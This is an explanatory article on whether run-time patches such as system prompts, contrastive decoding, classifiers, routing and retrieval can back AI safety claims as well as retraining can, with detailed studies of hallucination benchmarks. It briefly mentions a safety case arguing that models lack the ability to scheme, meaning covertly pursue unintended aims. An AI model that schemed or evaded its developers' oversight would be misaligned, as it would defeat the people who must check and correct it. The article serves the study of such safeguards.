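# Can inference-time patches stand in for training fixes in AI safety claims?

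## What are an inference-time patch, a training fix and a safety claim?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots, coding assistants and search summaries run on such models, and all of them sometimes produce false or harmful answers. A company that finds such a failure in a product already on sale has two broad remedies. It can apply a training fix, which means retraining the model to remove the failure and so changing the numbers inside it. Or it can apply an inference-time patch, which leaves those numbers as they are and changes how the model runs, with a new standing instruction, a document search, a different rule for picking words, or a second program that screens the answers.

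Developers commonly use both inference-time patches and training fixes, and then make a safety claim, which is a statement to users, buyers or regulators that the product fails no more than a stated amount under stated conditions. Whether a patch can support such a claim as well as a training fix could depends partly on engineering and partly on evidence, and both depend on how the models work.

### From scores to words

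A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives it in the usual form, in which the probability of a token t is

p(t) = exp(z(t) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

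Here z(t) is the token's logit, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer chooses. Lowering the temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens.

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and give it the opening "The capital of Australia is".

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
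| Canberra | 2.0 | 57% | 72% |
| Sydney | 1.5 | 35% | 27% |
| Melbourne | 0.0 | 8% | 1% |

The decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here Canberra. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 the toy model names the wrong city in about 43 runs out of 100, and at 0.5 in about 28. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) points out. Between these two rules, top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. With k = 2 or p = 0.9, Melbourne drops out and the other two cities' probabilities are rescaled to 62% and 38%. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, a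 loop that *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes.

Greedy decoding looks safe in this example only because the right answer has the highest logit. If Sydney had a logit of 2.5, greedy decoding would give the wrong capital every time, while sampling would sometimes give the right one.

### Changing the weights and changing the run

The logits come from the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights. Inference runs the model, with the weights fixed, to answer requests. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates training-time methods, which replace the model's weights, from inference-time methods, which keep the weights and put a mechanism around the model to control what goes in or comes out.

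Suppose the toy model's developer wants it to name fewer wrong capitals. A patch could subtract 1.0 from Sydney's logit after the model has computed it, which cuts Sydney from 35% to 16% at a temperature of 1. A training fix could adjust the weights until the model computes the lower logit itself. The results are identical for this sentence but may differ for others. A rule that always subtracts 1.0 from Sydney also lowers it after "The Opera House stands in", where Sydney is correct. Retraining can have side effects too, since the model uses the same weights for every prompt, but they will usually differ from the patch's side effects and be harder to predict from reading the change.

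Real patches act at six places:

- System prompt: the developer adds standing instructions, such as a safety reminder, to the text that the model reads along with the user's message.
- Retrieved documents: a search program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation.
- Decoding rule: the developer changes how logits lead to a token, as in contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of a deliberately weakened run of the model.
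- Internal activations: the developer alters the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to its logits, a technique known as steering.
- Checkers on input and output: a separate program or model screens requests or answers and blocks or corrects some of them.
- Routing: the system sends certain requests to a different model.

Steering and decoding methods are easy to confuse because both intervene while the model is running. *GrAInS* (2025) distinguishes them by depth, describing decoding methods as working only at the output layer, without changing the model's internal representations. Steering, as *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) defines it, intervenes on those representations during the forward pass, the computation from input to logits.

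A method that leaves the model's weights unchanged is a patch, however much computing it uses. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) proposes a method that runs the model repeatedly on slightly altered versions of one prompt, scores the answers for harm with an outside moderation service, and adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the prompt until the harm score falls. This is a patch because the model's weights stay the same, although the process resembles training. A patch can also use a separate trained model as a checker. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, retrained the classifier that screens biology requests to its model Fable 5, it improved a patch for Fable rather than making a training fix, because only the classifier's weights changed.

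Training fixes come in four main kinds:

- Data filtering: the developer removes unwanted material before the model learns from it.
- Supervised fine-tuning: the developer trains the model further on sample requests paired with the answers it ought to give.
- Preference or reward training: the developer adjusts the weights toward answers that people, or a scoring model, rate more highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are the best-known methods.
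- Training to abstain: the developer rewards the model for answering "I don't know" in place of a wrong guess.

Developers can address some failures with either a training fix or an inference-time patch. They can train a model to abstain, tell it to abstain in the system prompt, or have a checker replace doubtful answers with an admission of ignorance. The user may see the same words in all three cases. Some defences combine the two approaches. Xu and colleagues describe methods that mark off trusted instructions from untrusted text in the prompt, and note that these methods often also need changes to the model or special training. A safety claim based on such a combination depends on both parts.

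### Why developers reach for patches

Speed is the reason companies give most openly for using inference-time patches. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately broad classifiers that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifiers' rules, preparing new training data and retraining them. In the meantime, most harmless biology questions also went to the less capable model.

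A patch is also easy to alter or withdraw. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard for requests about building advanced AI models, and some AI researchers objected to it. Within days, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, so users could see when a flagged request had gone to another model. A company can make a change like this in the software around the model, without retraining the model and repeating every test of it.

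Patches and training fixes also differ in the resources they need. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, observe that training methods need large amounts of labelled data, computing power and expert oversight, and that each new requirement from a regulator or a new use of the product means training again. Patches avoid this retraining, but many add work to every request, whereas a developer retrains only once per fix. *GrAInS* lists extra model evaluations and repeated forward passes among the things inference-time methods typically require, and Xu and colleagues count added delay among the main obstacles to deep safety analysis at run time.

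Many firms can use only inference-time patches. A small company that builds a service on someone else's model usually reaches it through an API, a connection that carries only text in and out, so it cannot change the weights. It also has fewer patches to choose from. Steering and decoding methods require access to hidden states or logits, as Saglam and Kalogerias note, so the company is left with prompts, retrieved documents, checkers and routing.

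### The parts of a safety claim

Engineers in older industries support safety claims with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". For an AI safety claim to be precise enough to check, the company must state what the claim is about, which failure it counts, the conditions of use, the rate of failure, and how long the claim is to hold.

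Patches cause the most trouble by making it unclear what a safety claim is about. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos. A claim that Fable resists misuse by would-be hackers may be true without being evidence about Mythos, because the difference between them lies outside the weights.

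Even "Fable" is not specific enough. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that blocked requests switch to another model by default in the company's apps, but that API customers must set this up themselves. It also says that the revised biology classifier reached Anthropic's own platforms on August 6, 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a time, the same model ran behind different checkers depending on where a customer had bought it.

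Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, show how a company might properly draw the boundary of a safety case. Their fictional robotics firm wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 model as a coding agent. The firm's safety case covers the model together with the software, permissions and controls the firm puts around it. The base model as Google supplies it is outside the boundary, so the firm vouches only for the instance it has configured.

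The failure must be defined just as carefully. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), reports factual errors both as a share of all claims in the answers and as a share of answers with at least one error. If every answer contains twenty claims and exactly one is false, the first rate is 5% and the second is 100%. OpenAI's account of why language models hallucinate also separates right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model can make fewer errors by abstaining more often, without getting any more questions right, so a company that claims fewer errors should also report how often the system declines to answer.

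Whether a test result applies to users depends on the conditions in which they use the model. OpenAI ran its August tests for disallowed content on the model "without system-level safeguards", using prompts chosen for their difficulty, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The results are useful for comparing models, but they do not give a failure rate for ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not claim that they do. In production, the company adds protections that these tests leave out, including a further safeguard against graphic sexual content.

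According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a safety case for an advanced AI system aims to show that the likelihood of catastrophic outcomes is below an acceptable threshold. Neither choosing that threshold nor showing that the system meets it is simple. The target in the robotics example is 1 in 10,000, and Barrett and colleagues list the lack of any derivation for that figure among the open weaknesses of their case. To show with 95% confidence, from tests alone, that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 independent trials under realistic conditions without a failure.

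Duration is the part of a safety claim that companies most easily leave vague. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case arguing that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the laboratory expected the case to hold into the near future but gave no date, and that the reviewers could not tell whether Google had used it to decide on a release or meant it as research. The robotics example is stricter. Its claim lasts three months, and if the firm moves from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, it must validate the system again before the agent may resume adding code to the company's products. By the same reasoning, a change to the prompt, checker or document collection should also lead to a new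 review. Developers like patches because they are easy to change, but those changes make more work for whoever must keep the claim up to date.

### Three senses of "stand in for"

With the parts of a claim in view, the idea that a patch can substitute for a training fix turns out to have at least three meanings:

- (a) The patch gives the same failure rate on a test.
- (b) The patch gives the same failure rate in real use.
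- (c) The patch supports the same safety claim with evidence as strong.

An inference-time patch and a training fix can score the same on a test but perform differently in use, and the test scores don't show which will do better. In an invented example, a pharmacy's chatbot states the wrong dose in 5 of every 100 test questions. Retraining lowers this to 1 in 100, and so does a checker that compares each answer with a table of doses. On the test, the checker is a full substitute for retraining. Then customers ask about medicines that aren't in the table, or write in languages that nobody tested, and the version with the checker gives a wrong dose in 3 of every 100 answers while the retrained version stays at 1. The retrained version could just as well have done worse, if retraining had fitted the model to the wording of the test questions.

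The evidence for a patch and a training fix can be equally strong even if their error rates differ. Suppose the pharmacy wants to claim no more than 4 wrong doses in 100 answers, for all its customers, over six months. Both versions meet that limit. For the checker, the pharmacy must show that the table stays current, that the checker runs on every answer in every app, and that it does not fail on the same questions as the model. For the retrained model, it must show that the improvement extends beyond the test questions and that the new weights have not introduced errors elsewhere. Either set of requirements could be harder to meet. A patch could also work very well even if the company cannot demonstrate it. The patch would then substitute for retraining in practice but not in the claim, because a buyer or regulator can judge the claim only by the evidence.

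## Does contrastive decoding reduce hallucination?

Contrastive decoding is a patch that runs a model twice for every token, once normally and once in a weakened form, and subtracts the weakened run's scores from the normal ones. Most recent work uses it to suppress hallucinations, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the model's input. Many papers report better scores on hallucination tests after adding it. Two groups of researchers have since examined where the gains came from. For the best-known versions, which work on pictures, they found causes that have little to do with hallucination. The results for text and translation are better supported.

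### Subtracting a weakened run

Contrastive decoding was first proposed to make generated text less repetitive and monotonous, according to *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models* (Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch, 2024). The original method, proposed by Li and colleagues in 2022, runs a weak "amateur" model beside a strong "expert" and favours the tokens that the expert rates much higher than the amateur does. A year later Chuang and colleagues adapted the idea to improve factual accuracy. Their method, DoLa, needs no second model because it contrasts a model's final layer with an earlier one (layers are the successive stages of the computation). It is based on the assumption that early layers hold less factual knowledge, according to *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues,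 2025).

Researchers then adapted the method to models that take a picture and a question together. These models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. A common explanation is that the model falls back on habit. Dining tables usually come with chairs, so it mentions a chair without having found one. A run that sees less of the picture should depend even more on habit, and subtracting it should leave the part of the score that comes from the picture. Three widely used methods differ in how they weaken the second run:

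- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) puts a misleading instruction in front of the question.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves the picture and question alone but, after the early layers, keeps only the pieces of the picture that the model attends to least.

All three use one formula, which Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*:

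z_cd = (1 + α) · z_normal − α · z_weakened

Here z is a token's logit and α sets the strength of the contrast. When α is 1, the usual value, the formula doubles the normal logit and subtracts the weakened one.

Subtraction on its own can promote an absurd token merely because the weakened run rated it lower still. The methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which admits a token only if

p(token) ≥ β · max p

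where p is the probability in the normal run and max p is that of the most probable token. With β at 0.1, VCD's default, a token needs at least a tenth of the leader's probability to stay in the running.

The answer to a yes-or-no question depends only on the margin, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a dog. The normal run gives a margin of +0.5, a weak Yes, and the noisy run gives +1.5, because the model now relies more on patterns from training than on the picture. With α at 1, the result is 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer changes to No, as the method's designers intended.

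If the normal margin is −0.5 and noise makes the model more inclined to say No, with a margin of −1.5, the result is 2 × (−0.5) + 1.5 = +0.5. The probability of Yes rises from 38% to 62%, both answers pass the plausibility constraint, and the answer flips to Yes whatever the picture shows. We need to measure which way the weakening moves the margin, because that determines whether the method removes or adds hallucinations.

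### Two tests, and what they count

Most papers on these methods rely on a test called POPE, which consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is in the picture, and half name one that is not. The absent objects are drawn at random (the "random" set), from the most common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear together with those in the picture ("adversarial"). The pictures come from public collections, including COCO and GQA.

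CHAIR, the other common test, checks free-form captions against a list of the objects that people have marked in each picture. Its main score, CHAIR-S, is the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the picture, so lower is better.

Both hallucinations (saying Yes to an absent object) and oversights (saying No to a present one) lower POPE accuracy. A method can therefore raise accuracy by reducing one type of error more than it increases the other.

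### More Yes answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) report such a trade in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They ran VCD and SID on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, using greedy decoding with and without the contrast. VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on random questions about COCO pictures, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on adversarial questions about GQA pictures. The share of Yes answers rose in both cases.

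The right answer is Yes for exactly half of the questions, so the accuracy and the share of Yes answers determine how many errors of each kind the model made. The last two columns show these errors as approximate percentages of all questions.

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes answers | Yes to an absent object | No to a present object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 1.0% | 11.9% |
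| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 17.6% | 4.4% |

VCD raised accuracy on the COCO questions but nearly quadrupled hallucinated answers. Accuracy rose because the model had been too reluctant to say Yes, so the extra Yes answers corrected more wrong No answers than they created hallucinations. On the GQA questions, the model already said Yes too often, and the extra Yes answers made it worse. A company could therefore quote the COCO accuracy correctly and still be wrong to present it as evidence of fewer hallucinations.

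VCD pushed answers towards Yes, as in the second dog example, because the weakened run it subtracted leaned towards No. With a noisy picture, the model said Yes to only 28.2% of the COCO questions, down from 39.2%. By the same arithmetic, it gave a false Yes to fewer than 1 question in 100, no more than the normal run did. The noise mostly made it miss objects that were there.

To test whether extra Yes answers could explain the gains, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that do nothing to detect hallucinations. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to Yes whenever the probabilities of Yes and No are close. They tested both methods on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaVA-v1.5 and on QwenVL, an open model from Alibaba, again with greedy decoding.

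On the random COCO questions, the second sham method beat VCD on every model, with 89.6% against 88.6% on the smaller LLaVA, 90.0% against 89.2% on the larger, and 88.2% against 87.7% on QwenVL. The added sentence scored below VCD on the smaller LLaVA (87.6%) but above it on the larger (90.2%). These gains faded on the adversarial questions, as VCD's did. Averaged over the random, popular and adversarial COCO questions, VCD and plain greedy decoding both scored about 85.5% on the smaller LLaVA.

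### A constraint that does the work of greedy decoding

If VCD yields no net gain, the choice of baseline partly explains the larger gains in earlier papers. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) points out that the POPE results published with VCD compare it with random sampling, and that calling this a greedy baseline would change the setting.

Sampling is a poor way to answer yes-or-no questions. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), greedy decoding beat top-p (nucleus) sampling on POPE in all four models tested. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell by 16.2% under sampling. Any addition that makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, as the plausibility constraint does, will therefore raise the score.

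Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a picture that contains no phone. Asked whether there is one, LLaVA gives Yes a probability of 8.8% and No 91.2%. Greedy decoding always answers No, correctly, while sampling answers Yes about 9 times in 100. With β at 0.1, the constraint removes any answer with a probability below 9.12%, so sampling can only produce No. The constraint has fixed the error before any contrast takes place. It removes the less likely answer whenever that answer's probability is below about 9.1%. Otherwise both answers remain, and sampling still picks between them at random.

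The constraint can also be used without the second run and the subtraction. Yin and colleagues tried this on GQA questions, where LLaVA's answers are closer to an even split between Yes and No and extra Yes answers help less. On the smaller LLaVA model, the constraint alone added 1.3 points to sampling on the popular questions and 1.2 on the adversarial ones, while full VCD added 1.4 and 1.3. On the random questions, the constraint added 1.6 points and full VCD added 2.8. The claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain is fair for two of the three question sets. On the random questions, VCD also raised the share of Yes answers from 45.6% to 52.5%, which may explain much of the remaining gain.

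### Does the correction find the errors?

Yin and colleagues studied the model's answers, so their results don't rule out that VCD recognises and corrects some hallucinations while a general drift towards Yes hides the benefit. Bendre and colleagues looked for such a benefit inside the model. They based their test on the premise that a correction aimed at hallucinations has to treat a hallucinated Yes differently from a correct one.

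LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 9,000 POPE questions about COCO pictures, using greedy decoding. Roughly 260 of its Yes answers were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. For each Yes answer, the shift was measured as the amount by which the contrast moves the margin between Yes and No.

The AUC measures selectivity. It is the probability that the method pushes a randomly chosen hallucinated Yes further towards No than a randomly chosen correct Yes. A perfect method scores 1, and chance is 0.5.

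| Method | AUC | Mean shift, hallucinated Yes | Mean shift, correct Yes | Hallucinated answers pushed towards Yes | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% | 85.0% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% | 85.0% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% | 85.9% |

Plain greedy decoding scored 85.5% on the same questions. VCD's AUC is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), and the method strengthened nearly every hallucination. SID's AUC is higher, but this is less impressive than it looks because SID pushes both kinds of answer towards Yes, only less strongly for the hallucinated ones. ICD moves most hallucinations in the right direction, but a shift of 0.17 will rarely overturn the typical margin of 3.16 in these answers.

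A result near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect selectivity. Bendre and colleagues checked this by constructing a shift that was selective by design. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values, to detect whether the object was in the picture, and made the shift large when the probe classified the object as absent. This shift scored 0.88. They also mixed a small selective component into each method's real shift and found that the test could detect a component 9 to 24 times smaller than the shift, so it would have detected a useful signal of any appreciable size.

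The probe also showed that the information was available, since it could detect whether the object was present from the eighth of the model's 32 layers onwards. VCD's shift stayed close to zero until well after that and peaked at the nineteenth layer. Timing alone proves little, because a late correction can still be an informed one. A more telling result is that the weakened run kept much of the same information about the picture, and nearly all of it with ICD, which alters only the instruction. Subtraction cancels a signal that is present in both runs.

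A simpler control supports the same conclusion without probes. Bendre and colleagues dropped the second run and added the same fixed number to every question's margin. The best number, +0.84, gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding and all three contrastive methods. They chose it using the same questions they scored it on, but a single number fitted to 9,000 questions is unlikely to overfit much.

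Another test, with nothing to tune, replaced each method's individual shifts with that method's average shift. VCD's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5% and SID's from 85.9% to 86.4%, while ICD's fell by 0.1 points. For VCD and SID, then, the part of the correction that responds to the individual picture lowered accuracy. The best constant doesn't reduce hallucination either, because it works by making the model answer Yes more often, which can add false Yes answers but can't remove any.

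### Captions

Captions have no Yes or No answer for a model to favour, so they need a different test. Bendre and colleagues had three open models describe 500 COCO images in detail, sampling at temperature 1 in every run except the greedy one. The table gives CHAIR-S with β set to 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
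| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD already includes the constraint, so if the contrast helped, VCD should beat the constraint alone, but it does worse on all three models. SID does better than the constraint on LLaVA and worse on the other two. Greedy decoding does best on all three. With 500 captions, the standard error of a score near 50 is about 2 points, so the 7-point gap between greedy decoding and VCD on LLaVA is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between greedy decoding and SID could well be.

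Bendre and colleagues say the constraint helps because it turns sampling into greedy decoding. It does so at high values of β, but their own measurements show a smaller effect at the default of 0.1. They asked the models a separate set of 60 questions about pictures and measured the share of distinct tokens that two answers had in common. LLaVA's constrained answers shared 41% with its greedy answers, compared with 34% for free sampling. The constraint probably helps mainly by removing very unlikely tokens, which *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* links to uncertain visual evidence and a higher risk of hallucination.

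Next they kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random noise that had the same average and spread. The noise carries no information about the picture. On LLaVA, the noise version scored 51.4, compared with 57.2 for VCD. A second version, with noise matched to SID, scored 51.5, compared with 51.8 for SID. Each score is an average of three runs.

The evidence on individual words is less one-sided. Among the object words in LLaVA's captions, VCD had raised the scores of 66.5% of the invented ones and 61.1% of the real ones. But this count overstates how often VCD promotes invented objects, because words whose scores it lowers are less likely to appear in the captions. Bendre and colleagues therefore also counted the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step. In seven of the nine combinations of model and method, the contrast moved the scores of most real and most invented objects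 in the same direction. On LLaVA, SID worked as its designers intended, raising the scores of 58.7% of the real objects and lowering those of 61.2% of the invented ones.

This caption test ran VCD with sampling and the baseline with greedy decoding, so it does not show the contrast's effect when both use greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues made that comparison on their own set of captions and got a CHAIR-S of 21.6 for plain greedy decoding, 25.4 with VCD and 24.9 with SID. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026), which proposes a rival method, has a similar table for LLaVA-v1.5, with 50.9 for greedy decoding, 54.6 with VCD and 48.0 with SID. The absolute scores differ because the set-ups do, but VCD did worse than plain greedy decoding in both papers. SID did worse than greedy decoding only in Yin and colleagues' test.

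### Text, translation and newer picture methods

In text, some gains remain when the comparison is with greedy decoding. In induce-then-contrast, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on 10,000 questions with false answers, then subtract the copy's scores from the original's. The method is still an inference-time patch because the original model's weights don't change, although the developer has to train and run a second model.

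They tested it on Llama2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions meant to test truthfulness. The share of questions on which the model scored the best answer highest rose from 37.6% to 46.3%. This version of TruthfulQA compares the model's scores for ready-made answers and involves no sampling, so a shift from sampling to greedy decoding cannot explain the rise. In biographies the model wrote, the share of correct facts rose from 63.8% with greedy decoding to 66.3% with the method. General ability hardly changed, as the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, went from 46.4% to 46.0%.

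The training seems to matter more than the subtraction. When Zhang and colleagues weakened the second run with a misleading prompt, the first TruthfulQA score rose only from 37.6% to 37.9%. DoLa lowered that score to 33.0%, though it raised another TruthfulQA measure, the probability the model gives to true answers as a group, from 54.6% to 60.8%. Contrasting a large model with a small one, as in the original method, also did worse than the large model alone at picking the best answer.

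Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) extend the trained-amateur approach in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*. They also train the weak model on slightly distorted inputs chosen to be especially hard for it. Compared with greedy decoding on Llama2-7B-Chat, their method raised the same TruthfulQA score to 50.1%. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model completes a passage factually, the gain was small for news (65.1% to 65.4%) and Wikipedia (57.0% to 59.2%) but large for expert topics (66.1% to 78.8%).

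The expert set has only 236 items, so the large gain amounts to about 30 more correct completions. Sheng and colleagues also trained several versions of the weak model on different kinds of data and reported the best one for each test, which inflates the result. When they replaced their chosen distortions with random ones, the expert score dropped to 55.5%, more than 10 points below greedy decoding. The method helped in their tests, but the benefit depends heavily on how the developer builds the weak model.

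The clearest sign that a contrast can work for the intended reason comes from translation. A translation model hallucinates when it stops relying on the source sentence and writes something fluent but unrelated. Waldendorf and colleagues built amateurs that receive little or nothing of the source and tested them on 21 language pairs with two open models. Their baseline was beam search, which keeps several partial translations and returns the most probable one overall. Like greedy decoding, beam search does not draw tokens at random, so the sampling problem does not arise.

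On sentences where the smaller model had hallucinated, the average quality score rose from 47.4 to 62.0. Some improvement is to be expected whenever researchers select a system's worst outputs and retry them with a different method, but the choice of amateur also made a large difference. Amateurs with most of the source removed helped most. On the larger model, using the smaller model as the amateur with the source intact gave no improvement (54.4 before, 54.2 after).

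However, contrastive decoding lowered the smaller model's quality on the sentences that weren't hallucinations, from 77.4 to 74.3. With those figures, it improves the average only if more than about 17% of sentences are hallucinations, and they are rare in translation. Waldendorf and colleagues reduced the damage by weakening the contrast whenever the model was confident. That version scored 60.7 on the hallucinated sentences and 77.0 on the others, which lowers the threshold to about 3%.

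Papers on newer image methods also report larger gains. Unlike VCD, Fox, the method in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, outperformed plain greedy decoding. Adding Fox to greedy decoding lowered CHAIR-S from 50.9 to 42.6 and raised the score on adversarial POPE questions from 79.1% to 82.4%.

It does little to support subtraction, though, because Fox adds its second run. For that run, Fox mutes the parts of the model that rely on standing instructions and spread their attention thinly over the picture, then adds the resulting logits to the normal ones. When the two runs produce similar logits, this roughly triples every logit, which under sampling works like cutting the temperature to a third. The greedy comparison rules that effect out, since tripling every logit doesn't change which token ranks highest.

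*CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the predictions of two weakened runs of the model. One run lacks the most important pieces of the picture. The other lacks the whole picture and the most important words, and it is given more weight as the caption grows because the model relies less on the picture as it writes. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the CHAIR-S score fell from 57.0 to 39.5, while the captions still named about as many of the real objects (76.3%, against 75.0% before). The share of real objects named matters because a method can lower CHAIR-S by saying less. In the same tests, ClearSight brought Qwen2-VL's score down to 13.5, but its captions named only 38.2% of the real objects, compared with 68.1% under ordinary sampling.

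*CRoPS* used nucleus sampling as its baseline, and its tables have no results for greedy decoding, but scores from the other papers allow a rough comparison. Greedy captions from the same LLaVA model scored 50.0 and 50.9 in those papers, so CRoPS would probably still lead on captions. It probably would not lead on POPE questions about COCO pictures, where it averaged 83.9% with that model, while plain greedy decoding scored between 84.8% and 85.5% in the three papers that report it.

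Even the caption result is in doubt on a newer model. CRoPS lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 6.3 points, but in tests by Bendre and colleagues, switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowered the score of the newer Qwen2.5-VL by 8.4 points. Greedy decoding also adds no running time, whereas Anand and colleagues' method took 652 seconds for a job that sampling finished in 215.

### How far the critique reaches

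The case against VCD is strong, but it rests on small models. Yin and colleagues used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and Bendre and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion. The internal measurements come from one model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, answering POPE questions about COCO pictures. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and free-form captions may behave differently. The main favourable results for text also come from a small model, Llama2-7B-Chat.

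Both critiques also concern only one kind of error, invented objects. CHAIR covers eighty kinds of object, so it misses invented objects outside that list. It also doesn't count wrong colours or false statements about what someone in the picture is doing. A method could fail to reduce invented objects and still reduce those other errors, or the reverse.

The critique applies more to particular ways of weakening a model than to contrastive decoding in general. Adding noise to an image made LLaVA overlook objects, and subtracting the noisy run's predictions encouraged it to report more objects. Hiding the source sentence made a translation model err much as it does when it hallucinates, and subtracting that run's predictions helped. A developer can test which case applies to a new variant by comparing it with greedy decoding, a constant shift and random noise, and an auditor can ask for the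 results.

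## How far does retrieval reduce false answers?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to draw on, so it can supply facts the model never learned, unlike contrastive decoding, which only reweights what the model already computes. When the answer is an entry in a reliable list, RAG removes nearly all invented answers. It helps much less when the model has to choose between documents or interpret them. Both effects appear in legal research, where researchers tested RAG products that companies had sold to lawyers as free of hallucination.

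### From question to answer

Suppose a lawyer asks when the US Supreme Court decided Brown v. Board of Education. A model working alone answers from whatever its training left in the weights, which is plenty for a famous case and may be almost nothing for an obscure one. A RAG system looks the case up first, in roughly five steps:

1. A search program turns the question into a query, either as keywords or as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning.
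2. It ranks the documents in a collection by how well they match the query and picks the top few.
3. The system cuts those documents down to excerpts.
4. The model receives the excerpts together with the question and writes an answer.
5. The model, or a separate program, attaches citations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that nearly every step in three products for American lawyers produced errors: Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis), and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI (both Thomson Reuters).

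The search can return the wrong document because search programs mostly look for similar words or meaning, and a passage can match on both and still be legally irrelevant. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by another judge, probably because the text used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

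When the collection lacks the right document or the search misses it, the model should say that it found no answer. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured how often models do this, using 5,314 multiple-choice questions about what a cited court case had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" correct. Six text-generating models still chose a wrong answer on 38% to 86% of those questions. The most cautious model, which returns probabilities instead of text, did so on 30%, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions where the right answer was listed. Most of the models tested were cheap and ran with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better.

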